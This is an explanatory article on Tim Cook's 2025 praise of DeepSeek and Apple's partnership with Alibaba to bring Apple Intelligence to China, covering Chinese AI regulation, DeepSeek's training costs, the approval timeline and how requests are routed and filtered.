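# Tim Cook on AI in China: his remarks on DeepSeek and Apple's partnership with Alibaba

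## Why Apple needed a Chinese partner for its AI features

Tim Cook was chief executive of Apple from 2011 until September 2026. In January and March 2025 he praised DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models had just unsettled financial markets. In the same months Apple chose another Chinese company, Alibaba, to help bring its AI features to iPhones in China, and US officials objected. The practical problem behind both episodes was that Apple was selling iPhones in China without features it advertised elsewhere, and it had little prospect of supplying them there on its own.

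Cook was still Apple's chief executive when he made his 2025 remarks, but Alibaba publicly announced the partnership two months into his successor's tenure. John Ternus, who had run hardware engineering, became chief executive on 1 September 2026, and Cook became executive chairman of the board (China Daily, *John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook as Apple CEO*, 2026). When Apple (2026) announced the handover in April, it wrote that Cook's new work would include "engaging with policymakers around the world".

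### How Apple Intelligence handles a request outside China

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features on Apple's phones, tablets and computers. It can rewrite or proofread text, summarize messages and generate images, and it includes a more capable version of the voice assistant Siri. Most of these features depend on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to understand and generate language. Outside China, a request can be processed in one of three places.

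When Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, it called on-device processing a cornerstone of the system (Apple, 2024). Many of the models, such as those behind the image generator Image Playground, run entirely on the phone. Requests to these models never leave the phone, so no server can keep them.

Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run, so the phone sends them to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers Apple built for the purpose. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why these requests are harder to protect than messages. A messaging service can encrypt a conversation from end to end because the operator never has to read it, but a language model has to process the text of a request to answer it, so the text must be unencrypted on a server at some point. Apple restricts what that server can do with the text.

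The phone builds a request from the prompt, the name of the requested model and some settings. It checks the certificates of a group of servers and encrypts the request so that only those servers, and not the machines that route the traffic, can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The chosen server computes the answer, sends it back and deletes the data. Apple left out the remote-access and general logging tools that data-center staff normally use, so its own administrators cannot see the data being processed.

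Apple publishes the software its servers run so that outsiders can check these promises, and a phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a version in the public log. This is much more than cloud companies usually offer. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so a version may handle requests for weeks before outside researchers can study it.

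The third destination is an outside chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the connection is off until the user enables it. Siri then sends a request straight to ChatGPT if the user tells it to. If the user does not mention ChatGPT but Siri's analysis suggests that it could help, Siri asks for permission first, although users can turn that confirmation off. The newer version, Siri AI, has no such switch. According to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, the user has to ask for ChatGPT before any prompt, photo or file is sent.

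At this third stage, the user is protected mostly by a contract. OpenAI receives the request, any attachments, and details such as the device type, language and approximate location, but not the user's IP address. If the user has no ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train on this material and may store it only if the law requires. If the user signs in, OpenAI's ordinary policies apply, and it may log the requests and train on them. Apple can hold OpenAI to these terms, but it has no technical means of enforcing them comparable to the locked-down servers of Private Cloud Compute. The same question of enforcement arises with any company that replaces ChatGPT.

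By 2026 Apple was relying on outside companies for AI in its home market too. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new generation of Apple models that draws on the technology behind Google's Gemini, with the most demanding work running on Google's cloud under software that Apple controls. Apple went to Google for capability and computing power, but it needed a Chinese partner to get permission to offer its AI features in China.

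Cook has said publicly for years that privacy is a fundamental human right, and this careful design reflects that view. Apple repeated the phrase in its handover announcement and credited him with making privacy and security imperative at the company. A human right does not depend on where someone bought a phone, so the view applies to Apple's Chinese customers as much as to its American ones.

### China's rules on generative AI

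OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Apple had nobody to fill the third place. Other companies could not easily offer the service through their own apps either. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) report that the operator of a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told the developers that they lacked the licence needed to operate in China.

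Apple's own models faced a different obstacle, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued these rules with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use. Article 22 defines a "provider" as any organization that uses the technology to offer such a service, so a phone maker could not expect to avoid the rules by putting another company's model into its product.

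The content duties are broad. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 9 holds the provider responsible for its model's output as the producer of that content. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal with the service must take measures ranging from a warning to cutting the user off, keep the records and report that as well. Under Article 19, inspectors can also require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms.

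To offer its AI features in China, Apple would have to adapt its models as well as translate its software. A model it had trained for American users would have to refuse questions about subjects that Chinese law prohibits, or answer them differently.

The duty to keep records is also hard to reconcile with servers that Apple designed to keep none. The two do not directly contradict each other, because the Chinese central government's rules require providers to record only the violations they discover. Article 11 also forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully retain inputs that identify a user, which is close to Apple's own position. But a company that cannot see what its users ask would probably struggle to convince a regulator that it will notice violations.

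Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An earlier draft had required an assessment of every public service, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures do not define the category, but it would be hard to argue that a writing assistant and question-answering tool on millions of phones falls outside it. Since 1 November 2025, a national standard from China's market regulator, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has set more detailed security requirements for training data, models and safety measures.

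None of these articles prohibits a foreign model. Article 20 provides for "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking, against services from abroad that break the rules. Article 23 refers foreign investors to the ordinary investment laws. On paper, a foreign company that met all the requirements could apply.

By March 2024 the CAC had approved 117 generative AI products, none from a foreign developer, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in GZERO Media's *Why Apple's having a rotten time in China*. MacRumors reported that June, in *Apple Seeks AI Partner for Apple Intelligence in China* (2024), that Apple had looked into getting its own model approved and concluded that regulators were unlikely to allow it. In November 2024 a Chinese official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" without a local partner. This was one official's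 remark rather than a rule, and it did not mean approval was impossible, but it agrees with the approval figures. A long process is also a serious problem for a company that releases new phones every autumn.

A Chinese partner could shorten the approval process. Under the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, a company with a new model submits it to the provincial internet office, which passes the application to the national CAC. A company whose service uses an already approved model through an API only has to register the service. A partner with an approved model would therefore give Apple a system that already met the content requirements, and possibly a simpler procedure. It is less clear how much Apple benefited from the simpler procedure, since Apple Intelligence appeared under its own name among the services whose filing the CAC completed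 in July 2026.

### Apple's sales in China

Apple had a lot of revenue at stake in China. *Apple posts record revenue (with a big slide in China sales)* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the company's sales in Greater China (the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan) fell 11.1% to $18.51 billion in the last quarter of 2024. That was about 15% of Apple's total revenue, which rose 4% to a record $124.3 billion. Apple's share of Chinese smartphone sales dropped from 19% in 2023 to 15% in 2024.

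Cook gave CNBC three reasons for the decline. Apple's distributors had changed the amount of unsold stock they held, the Chinese government had not yet introduced the national subsidy that later supported phone sales, and Apple Intelligence was not available in China. He also said that iPhones had sold better in markets with Apple Intelligence than in those without it.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the early markets differed from China in many ways besides AI. Apple launched the features in US English and added other languages over the following year, so those markets were mainly English-speaking. In China, Apple faced strong local brands such as Vivo and Honor, which already had AI in their phones, and a government that had largely banned Apple's devices from official use, as GZERO Media noted in 2024. Nusca also reports that Apple's sales in Greater China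 fell 12.9% in the same quarter a year earlier, months before Apple had announced Apple Intelligence anywhere, so the missing features may have made the slump worse but cannot have started it.

The slump has since ended. Revenue from Greater China was still falling in the September quarter of 2025, when it dropped about 4% from a year earlier to $14.5 billion, according to Quartz. In the September quarter of 2026 it rose 21% to $17.54 billion, according to TechNode's *Apple's Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026). That was less than the $18.75 billion analysts had expected and 6.8% below the previous quarter, but the annual growth was faster than that of Apple's total revenue, which rose 12% to $114.5 billion (Apple, 2026). Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) puts Apple's revenue for the full fiscal year at a record $478.83 billion.

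Apple achieved that recovery before its AI features were generally available in China. The quarter closed on 26 September 2026, and Alibaba did not announce the integration of its Qwen models until 31 October, with a test version for developers due on 4 November and a public release in December, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026). The features might have lifted sales further, and the shortfall against forecasts is consistent with that. But Chinese customers evidently would buy iPhones in large numbers without them, so the commercial need for a partner looks less pressing than it did at the start of 2025. At that time, Chinese sales had fallen in two consecutive holiday quarters, and Cook had a set of features he could not offer there.

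## What Cook said about DeepSeek in January and March 2025

Cook first spoke about DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, on a call with analysts after Apple's weak sales figures for China. A Morgan Stanley analyst had just asked him why iPhones were selling poorly there. The next questioner, Ben Reitzes of the research firm Melius, asked about DeepSeek in connection with Apple's costs, and Cook's answer did not concern China.

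### The earnings call

Bakst (2025) published a transcript of the call in *Apple CEO Tim Cook dodges question on Trump tariffs*. Reitzes told Cook there was a perception that Apple would benefit greatly from cheaper computing. He asked whether "the DeepSeek situation" had changed Cook's view of Apple's profit margins, and added that costs would probably have come down anyway.

"In general, I think innovation that drives efficiency is a good thing," Cook replied, adding that one saw this in "that model". He then said that Apple's tight integration of silicon and software would continue to serve it well, that the company ran AI both on the device and in a private cloud with a similar architecture, and that it had always been "prudent and deliberate" about capital spending. A second transcript, in Snell's *This is Tim (and Kevan!)*, differs only in trivial details.

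Cook did not name DeepSeek in this answer. He approved of a general principle, cited the model as an example, and spent most of his time arguing that Apple's strategy was sound. He did not say whether margins would improve.

He ended by saying that Apple used "a hybrid model". 9to5Mac's *Apple CEO Tim Cook responds to DeepSeek AI arrival* took this to mean Apple's own AI combined with ChatGPT. But Cook used the phrase in a sentence about capital spending, so he may have meant that Apple owns some of its computing capacity and rents the rest. In both cases, Apple avoids paying to build everything itself.

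### What DeepSeek had made cheaper

The efficiency Cook praised comes mainly from how DeepSeek designed and trained DeepSeek-V3, the large language model behind its better-known reasoning model, R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design and training of V3.

V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and one more that processes every token (a word or part of a word). For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts and uses only the eight with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which greatly reduces the amount of calculation.

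The design works badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the chips holding the other experts are then mostly idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score that affected only the selection of experts. After every training step, they lowered this adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them.

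The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). The engineers assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million.

Many accounts give this figure as the cost of R1. For example, a passage in *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on automated writing, puts R1's training cost at about $5.58 million. R1's own cost was much lower, and DeepSeek's researchers reported it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using the same rental price.

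| Training stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, a first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
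| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1 cost so little because DeepSeek started with V3's existing base model and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. On mathematics and coding problems, a program checked whether each answer was correct, and training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. Training both models from scratch would cost about $5.87 million at the same prices. CTV News reported that the January version of the paper did not include R1's share of that cost, so journalists could not have known it when Cook spoke.

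Even the combined figure is far below what DeepSeek spent on developing the models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure is chip time multiplied by a rental price, so it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. V3's final training used reasoning examples from an earlier model in the R1 series, and 5,000 GPU hours look far too few to have covered making that model as well. Outside estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

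This also weakens the popular comparison with OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

These corrections don't contradict Cook's remark, because he mentioned no price and the savings in computation were real. R1 was also a strong model for its time. It solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It did worse than o1 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30.1% against 47.0%.

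### Whether cheap models help Apple

The idea behind Reitzes's question was already popular. DeepSeek's success had sent some technology shares down sharply that week, but Apple's had barely moved. Hours before the call, *Experts say the surprising success of DeepSeek is a 'validation'* (Nolan, 2025) collected explanations from analysts and executives.

They argue that Apple, which mostly sells devices and services, does not need to recover the cost of a huge AI data center by charging for access to a model. If good models become cheap, companies that spent heavily on computing may have overpaid, while Apple can buy or download what it needs. If the models also become small, they can run on phones that customers have already bought. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Nolan that Apple should want as many open-source breakthroughs as possible for this reason.

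The argument is reasonable on spending but weaker on phones. Forrester analyst Thomas Husson called DeepSeek's model "smaller" and thought it validated Apple's on-device approach, but V3 and R1 are large models. Activating only 37 billion parameters at a time reduces the calculation needed, but the system still has to store all 671 billion because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, that takes about 671 gigabytes, and an iPhone 16 has 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's recommended setup used at least 32 GPUs to read a prompt and 320 to write the answer, and DeepSeek listed the size of this setup among V3's limitations.

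DeepSeek released models that might fit on a phone. Its researchers used about 800,000 examples to train six existing models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, to reason more like R1. Four, including the smallest, were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the other two came from Meta's Llama family. The DeepSeek models best suited to an iPhone were therefore retrained models from Alibaba, which became Apple's partner in China.

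Levie was also wrong to say that Apple "wasn't in the business of training their own models", because it had built its own for Apple Intelligence. Cheaper training methods could still help Apple, though in a different way from free models it could download.

A more basic problem is that Apple's rivals can use cheap models too. Huawei and Xiaomi can put an open-weight model on their phones as easily as Apple can, and in China they did not face Apple's problems with approval. Falling costs might therefore make AI features standard on every phone and give customers no particular reason to choose an iPhone. William Kerwin of Morningstar liked Apple's position but told Nolan he was less optimistic about AI's effect on its hardware sales.

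Apple's margins show little sign of the effect Reitzes asked about. Kevan Parekh, the finance chief, forecast a gross margin of 46.5% to 47.5% for the following quarter, roughly level with the 46.9% Apple had just reported. He attributed the forecast to exchange rates, favorable costs, seasonal sales and the share of revenue from services, and did not mention AI. A year later Apple forecast 48% to 49%, which Fortune (2026) presented as an example of Cook's skill with supply chains. Cheaper AI may have contributed, but neither Parekh's explanation nor Fortune's depends on it.

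### The remark in Beijing

Cook's second remark was much shorter. On 23 March 2025 he was in Beijing for the China Development Forum, an annual event at which the Chinese government tries to attract foreign investment. Cao reported in *Apple's Cook praises DeepSeek ahead of Shanghai developer conference* that Cook told the official China News Service on the sidelines that DeepSeek's models were "excellent". He did not elaborate. Apple was waiting for approval to offer Apple Intelligence in mainland China, and was due to hold a conference for Chinese developers in Shanghai two days later.

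Other accounts differ about what he was praising. The Standard (2025), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that someone asked Cook during the opening ceremony whether he had tried DeepSeek's chatbot, and he praised the user experience. That would make his remark a customer's opinion of an app, while Cao's version is closer to a judgment of the technology. The reported question also explains why Cook was talking about DeepSeek.

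Lee and Hsiao report in *Tim Cook revisits China* that he called his experience "fantastic", though the different adjective may only reflect translation. They also report that he discussed DeepSeek's lower training and operating costs and Apple's integration of hardware and software across devices and the cloud. This closely resembles his January exchange with Reitzes and conflicts with Cao's report that he did not elaborate. Lee and Hsiao compiled their article from other outlets, so they probably merged the two occasions. The safest version is that Cook gave a brief, favorable answer to a question about DeepSeek.

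Some coverage made Cook's comments sound stronger. Cao wrote that Cook "recommended" the models, and heise online's *Tim Cook praises China's AI DeepSeek* described the comments as a warm recommendation but noted that Cook gave no reasons.

On the same trip, Cook gave stronger praise to Chinese software developers. In an interview with China Daily on 25 March, he said that "the creativeness of Chinese developers is second to none" and predicted that more Chinese apps would become popular abroad. *Apple CEO hails Chinese innovation* (Ma and Hu, 2025) makes clear that he meant the people who write apps for Apple's devices, so the remark is not evidence of what he thought of DeepSeek.

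### The criticism that he ignored DeepSeek's security flaws

By March, DeepSeek had a poor security record. 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook says China's DeepSeek AI is 'excellent' during visit to country* reported that the service had exposed chat histories and other sensitive data, and that researchers had found several security flaws in its iPhone app. US officials were examining the implications for national security, and Italy's data protection authority wanted to know how the company used personal data. The site complained that Cook had praised DeepSeek despite these problems.

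How much this criticism matters depends on which account of the remark is right. V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so another company can run them on its own servers without sending anything to DeepSeek. Someone could consistently admire the models and distrust the service, because a leaky database or a badly written app does not make the models worse. But if The Standard is right that Cook was praising the experience of using the chatbot, he was praising the product that had the flaws. That would fit poorly with his statements about privacy, especially as Apple was distributing the app through its own store.

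Neither of Cook's remarks addressed safety, governance or censorship, including DeepSeek's censorship of Chinese history, which Heise online pointed out. The questions partly explain this, since Reitzes asked about margins and the question in Beijing was whether Cook had tried the chatbot. The remarks therefore do not show whether he thought these issues were important or how he thought governments or companies should control AI.

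### Endorsement, courtesy or a hint of a deal

The January remark is the better evidence that Cook saw some merit in DeepSeek's work, because he was speaking to investors and had no Chinese host to please. He did have another motive, since the idea that AI was becoming cheaper made Apple's low spending look wise, but he could have discussed Apple's strategy without complimenting the model. His use of "excellent" in March is consistent with the January remark. Together, the remarks support a limited endorsement of DeepSeek's engineering, but they don't cover the company's conduct or its service.

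Courtesy is the more convincing explanation for the March remark on its own. AppleInsider's *Tim Cook's very light praise for DeepSeek is good politics, not endorsement* contrasted his single word about DeepSeek with his enthusiasm about Chinese developers, and concluded that he sounded as if he had been pressed for a comment. 9to5Mac also thought he had given the shortest diplomatic answer available. It would have been odd for Cook to risk giving state media a cool reply about a company that had become a source of national pride while Apple needed approval from Chinese regulators.

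He also praised Chinese companies and workers on other visits. Fortune (2024) reported that he complimented the carmaker BYD around the time of the March 2024 forum. That November, he told a Beijing conference that Apple could not do what it did without its Chinese partners.

At the forum in March 2026, Cook praised Chinese developers and the automation of Chinese factories, and said that Apple and China shared environmental goals. He also quoted the proverb that a single tree does not make a forest. According to Fortune's *Apple CEO praises China partners as Beijing applies pressure* (2026), Apple had just cut the fees it charged Chinese app developers, and the Communist Party's People's Daily had responded by demanding further changes to Apple's "monopolistic" practices. Cook's reported remarks do not mention DeepSeek. His compliments seem to have matched Apple's business needs in China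 at the time, which in 2026 meant keeping developers and regulators content.

The third interpretation, that Cook was hinting at a partnership with DeepSeek, has the least support. MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Praises China's DeepSeek* (2025) noted that he did not say whether Apple would seek one. Speculation grew when he went on to Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, and visited Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had studied. But Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou, and Apple had already chosen it as a partner after rejecting DeepSeek.

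## The Alibaba partnership, from selection to approval

Apple had settled on Alibaba more than a month before Cook, in Beijing, called DeepSeek's models excellent. The Information, an American technology news site, reported the choice on 11 February 2025. According to the report, Apple had first picked Baidu, the company behind China's best-known search engine, but Baidu's models fell short of Apple's standards. Apple then considered other Chinese developers and passed over DeepSeek because the company had too few staff and too little experience with a large customer.

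If that account is right, Apple's objection to DeepSeek was practical. A partner would have to answer requests from millions of phones, fix faults on Apple's schedule and deal with regulators. A small research company could build very good models and still be poor at all of this. Cook's praise for DeepSeek's engineering is therefore consistent with Apple choosing another partner. But The Information relied on unnamed sources, and Apple has not explained its choice.

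Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the deal in Dubai that week, but Apple did not comment. Tsai said Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and had chosen Alibaba, adding, "They want to use our AI to power their phones." Preston reported the remarks for The Verge.

### The wait for approval

The two companies still needed approval from the CAC, China's internet regulator, and their applications stalled in 2025. In June, the Financial Times reported that trade tension between China and the United States was holding them up. In the autumn, PhoneArena still thought the next two updates to iOS 26 might bring the features to China. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman was less hopeful, saying in November that Apple was still working on the problem and that the launch date was uncertain (reported in 思瀚, 2025, *古尔曼:Apple Intelligence 在中国市场的发布日期无法确定*).

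On 31 March 2026, iPhone users in mainland China reported that Apple Intelligence had appeared on their phones. Apple said this was not an official launch. According to City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, Gurman suspected a mistake, partly because the system seemed to use Google's reverse image search and China blocks Google's services. He then reported that Apple had taken the features offline. In a post quoted by Apple World Today (2026), he wrote that they had been ready for months but Apple did not yet have approval. This suggests that the delay by then was mostly regulatory rather than technical, although a version that depended on Google would not have been ready for Chinese customers.

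On 15 July 2026, the CAC announced that it had completed the filing of seven generative AI services that run on smartphones, including Apple Intelligence, Huawei's Xiaoyi and OPPO's AndesGPT, according to TechNode (2026). Alibaba said the same day that Apple would integrate Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, into Apple Intelligence on iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset. However, the approval applied only to iPhones and left the timing for the other devices unclear, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*.

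Apple nevertheless published instructions for Macs first. On 8 August, Reuters reporter Baptista found a Chinese-language guide on Apple's support site that explained how Mac users could connect Qwen to Siri and to Writing Tools, Apple's feature for editing text. The guide described Qwen as an extension that users could choose to connect. Apple withdrew it in less than a day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026).

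Phones also need a network access permit from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In mid-October the South China Morning Post reported that the ministry had issued permits for the use of two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang, on the folding iPhone Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) cites that report and a Bloomberg report that gave December as the launch date.

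Cook, by then executive chairman, said in Shanghai on 15 October that Apple Intelligence had approval for China. Apple and Alibaba announced the details on 31 October, and developers in China could try the features from 4 November in a test version of iOS 27.3.

On 7 December 2026, Apple had still not released iOS 27.3 to the public, but it gave developers a release candidate, which becomes the final version unless testing finds more problems. Blake (2026), in *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here*, considered 14 December a likely release date based on the timing of the previous update, but Apple had not announced a date.

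### What happens to a request in the Chinese version

DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* describes a test of the developer version on an iPhone 16 Pro. In one example, an employee has drafted a blunt message telling a manager that this month's targets are too high and that the team needs either more people or less work. The employee wants to make it more tactful.

One of the two ways to do this in Writing Tools is for the employee to select the draft and ask for a friendlier or more formal version. The phone appears to handle these requests itself. TechNode reported that developers found text in the code of an earlier test version, iOS 27 beta 5, stating that requests would stay on the device and that neither Apple nor the local company supplying a required "security mechanism" would receive them.

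The employee can instead choose "Compose with Qwen" and describe the email they want. This sends the request to Alibaba. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) sets out the procedure that the companies announced:

1. The user decides whether to turn on the Qwen integration at all, and can sign in through Apple or with an existing Qwen account.
2. Before a question, document or image goes to Qwen, the phone asks for permission.
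3. If the user agrees, Alibaba receives the material and Qwen generates the answer, which can include images as well as text.
4. Alibaba does not use the request or the response to train its models.

Siri can set an alarm by itself, even if the user changes the time mid-sentence. It can call on Qwen for some questions that need broader knowledge or concern a photo, PDF or presentation. In the test DoNews describes, Siri answered simple questions directly but could send the user to Alibaba's Qwen app for more complicated errands, such as shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip. That app can then use other services, including the online shop Taobao and the courier SF Express.

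Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera is pointed at, involves a second Chinese company, Baidu. Holding down the camera button brings up three options. "Ask" sends the picture to Qwen. A user can, for example, point the phone at an English menu and ask which dishes suit someone who avoids seafood. "Translate" translates the text in view. "Search" looks for similar pictures, by default through Baidu's image search, though results can also come from shopping apps on the phone.

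| What the user does | Where the request goes |
|---|---|
| Rewrites, proofreads or summarizes a text | Stays on the phone, according to the beta code |
| Asks Siri to set an alarm | Siri handles it without Qwen |
| Asks Siri about a PDF or photo | Alibaba's Qwen, after permission |
| Uses "Compose with Qwen" | Alibaba's Qwen, after permission |
| Uses "Ask" in Visual Intelligence | Alibaba's Qwen, after permission |
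| Uses "Search" in Visual Intelligence | Baidu by default |
| Shops or books through the Qwen app | Alibaba's app and the services connected to it |

This image search is the only part of the system clearly linked to Baidu in the November test. Counterpoint Research's *With China in Apple's AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026) names both Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's technical partners, which makes their roles sound more equal than they are in the developer version.

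Alibaba's role in China resembles OpenAI's in other countries, but some terms differ. OpenAI promises not to train on requests unless the user is signed in. Alibaba's promise, as China Daily reports it, has no such exception, so Chinese users get better terms on this point.

Alibaba could store users' data without training on it. It has to meet China's record-keeping and reporting requirements, and requests from signed-in accounts are easy to link to a person. Apple hides users' IP addresses from OpenAI, but the reported terms with Alibaba include no promise to do the same. Once a task moves into the Qwen app, the user is dealing with Alibaba directly, and Alibaba's ordinary terms probably apply.

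9to5Mac doubted in August that Chinese users would get the privacy protections of Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The evidence since then suggests that the Chinese version may not use those servers. The CAC registered an on-device service, and according to the beta code, requests would not go to Apple. If so, simple requests stay on the phone, which is good for privacy, but users have to send anything too demanding for the phone to Alibaba or do without it.

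### What is missing

Apple introduced most of the features in the Chinese version elsewhere in 2024 and 2025. They include live translation of calls and messages, summaries of emails and notifications, a tool for removing objects from photos, and Genmoji, which makes emoji from a description. The features work on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo. Other kinds of device will follow when Apple has the necessary approvals, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026).

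The largest omission is Siri AI, the much more capable assistant Apple presented in June 2026. The separate Siri app and the other new features from that event are missing too, as are the image generator Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji. Bloomberg also reported that the text-generation tools would be limited.

Apple has not explained these gaps, but Google's role is a plausible reason for the absence of Siri AI. Apple would need to replace Google's technology and cloud in China or persuade regulators to accept them. Google's role cannot explain the absence of Image Playground, whose models run on the phone. Chinese users will be able to generate images through Qwen, so in practice Apple has left open-ended image generation to a Chinese company that already answers to the CAC for what its models produce.

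### Whose model runs on the phone

Many reports have given the impression that Qwen runs the whole system. *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) is typical, and Tsai's remark about powering Apple's phones gave the same impression. Alibaba had released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips, and BGR concluded in *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* (2025) that Apple devices in China would use them. But any developer can use MLX, so the release showed only that Qwen3 could run on Apple's hardware.

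China's published rules do not ban foreign models, though a regulator can impose requirements beyond them. Some of these reports assume otherwise. 9to5Mac wrote that the law permits only Chinese models, and BGR attributed a similar claim to Bloomberg.

The announcement of 31 October fits better with a system in which Apple's own models handle the basic features. Users can leave Qwen switched off, and the features that depend on it carry its name or ask for permission first. China Daily lists rewriting, proofreading and summaries separately from the Qwen functions. The beta code also suggests this, since it identified the local company as the supplier of a security mechanism and did not mention a model from that company. Bloomberg had already reported in February 2025 that Apple would keep its own models on the device and add a layer of Alibaba software to filter them.

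Two pieces of official evidence don't settle whose models Apple Intelligence uses. The CAC listed the service under Apple's name, but a company can also register a service as its own when it builds it on someone else's approved model. The ministry's permits name Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang. This could mean that Alibaba's models run on the phone, or it could refer to the optional functions, because "Compose with Qwen" produces both text and images.

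Apple's own models therefore probably run the on-device features, and Qwen handles the requests that users agree to send to it. The October announcement does not specify who made the on-device models, however, and a version of Qwen could in principle run on the phone without sending anything to Alibaba.

### The filtering layer

A model's output is more difficult for a government to control when the model runs on the phone. The operator of an online chatbot can block a question on its servers and change the list of forbidden subjects within minutes. Apple's on-device models work without a server, so any check must also run on the phone.

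According to Bloomberg's reports of February 2025 and October 2026, Apple and Alibaba built a filtering layer that sits on top of the models and screens out material the Chinese government objects to. Apple also has to give the government a say over updates to the models. These requirements apply only to devices bought in China, according to BGR's summary of the February report.

The code in iOS 27 beta 5 supports part of this account. It referred to a security mechanism, provided by a local company, that the phone downloads and updates automatically. Automatic updates would let the company add newly forbidden subjects without waiting for a new version of iOS. According to the code, Apple would also collect information anonymously and share it in aggregate. TechNode's report does not name the recipient, but aggregate data could help show a regulator that the filter works without revealing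 what any one person asked.

With a filter on the phone, Apple could block answers that China's rules forbid while keeping requests off its servers. If the filter reported nothing about individuals, it would be consistent with Cook's public statements about privacy, which mostly concern who can see a user's data. It would still raise the separate issue of censorship, because it would restrict what the user can read and write.

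The evidence for the different parts of this account varies a good deal:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Qwen is optional, and the phone asks before sending anything to it | Announced by Apple |
| Alibaba will not train on requests or responses | Announced by Alibaba |
| A local company supplies a security mechanism that updates itself | Code in a test version of iOS 27 |
| Alibaba helped build that mechanism, and it censors output | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources |
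| The Chinese government has a say over model updates | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources |

The code did not name the local company, so it does not confirm Alibaba's role, and Apple could have changed the design before release. Still, the code matches the unusual arrangement Bloomberg's sources described, in which an outside company supplies a compulsory safety component for Apple's software.

Much less is known about how the filter behaves. It might refuse a request, remove part of an answer or steer the model toward approved wording. Users would notice a refusal much more easily than steered wording. The government's reported say over updates could matter more over time. If officials must clear each new model, iPhones in China may keep running older models while Apple improves the features elsewhere. Apple would also have a reason to avoid changes that could reopen the approval.

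## Objections in Washington and the replies to them

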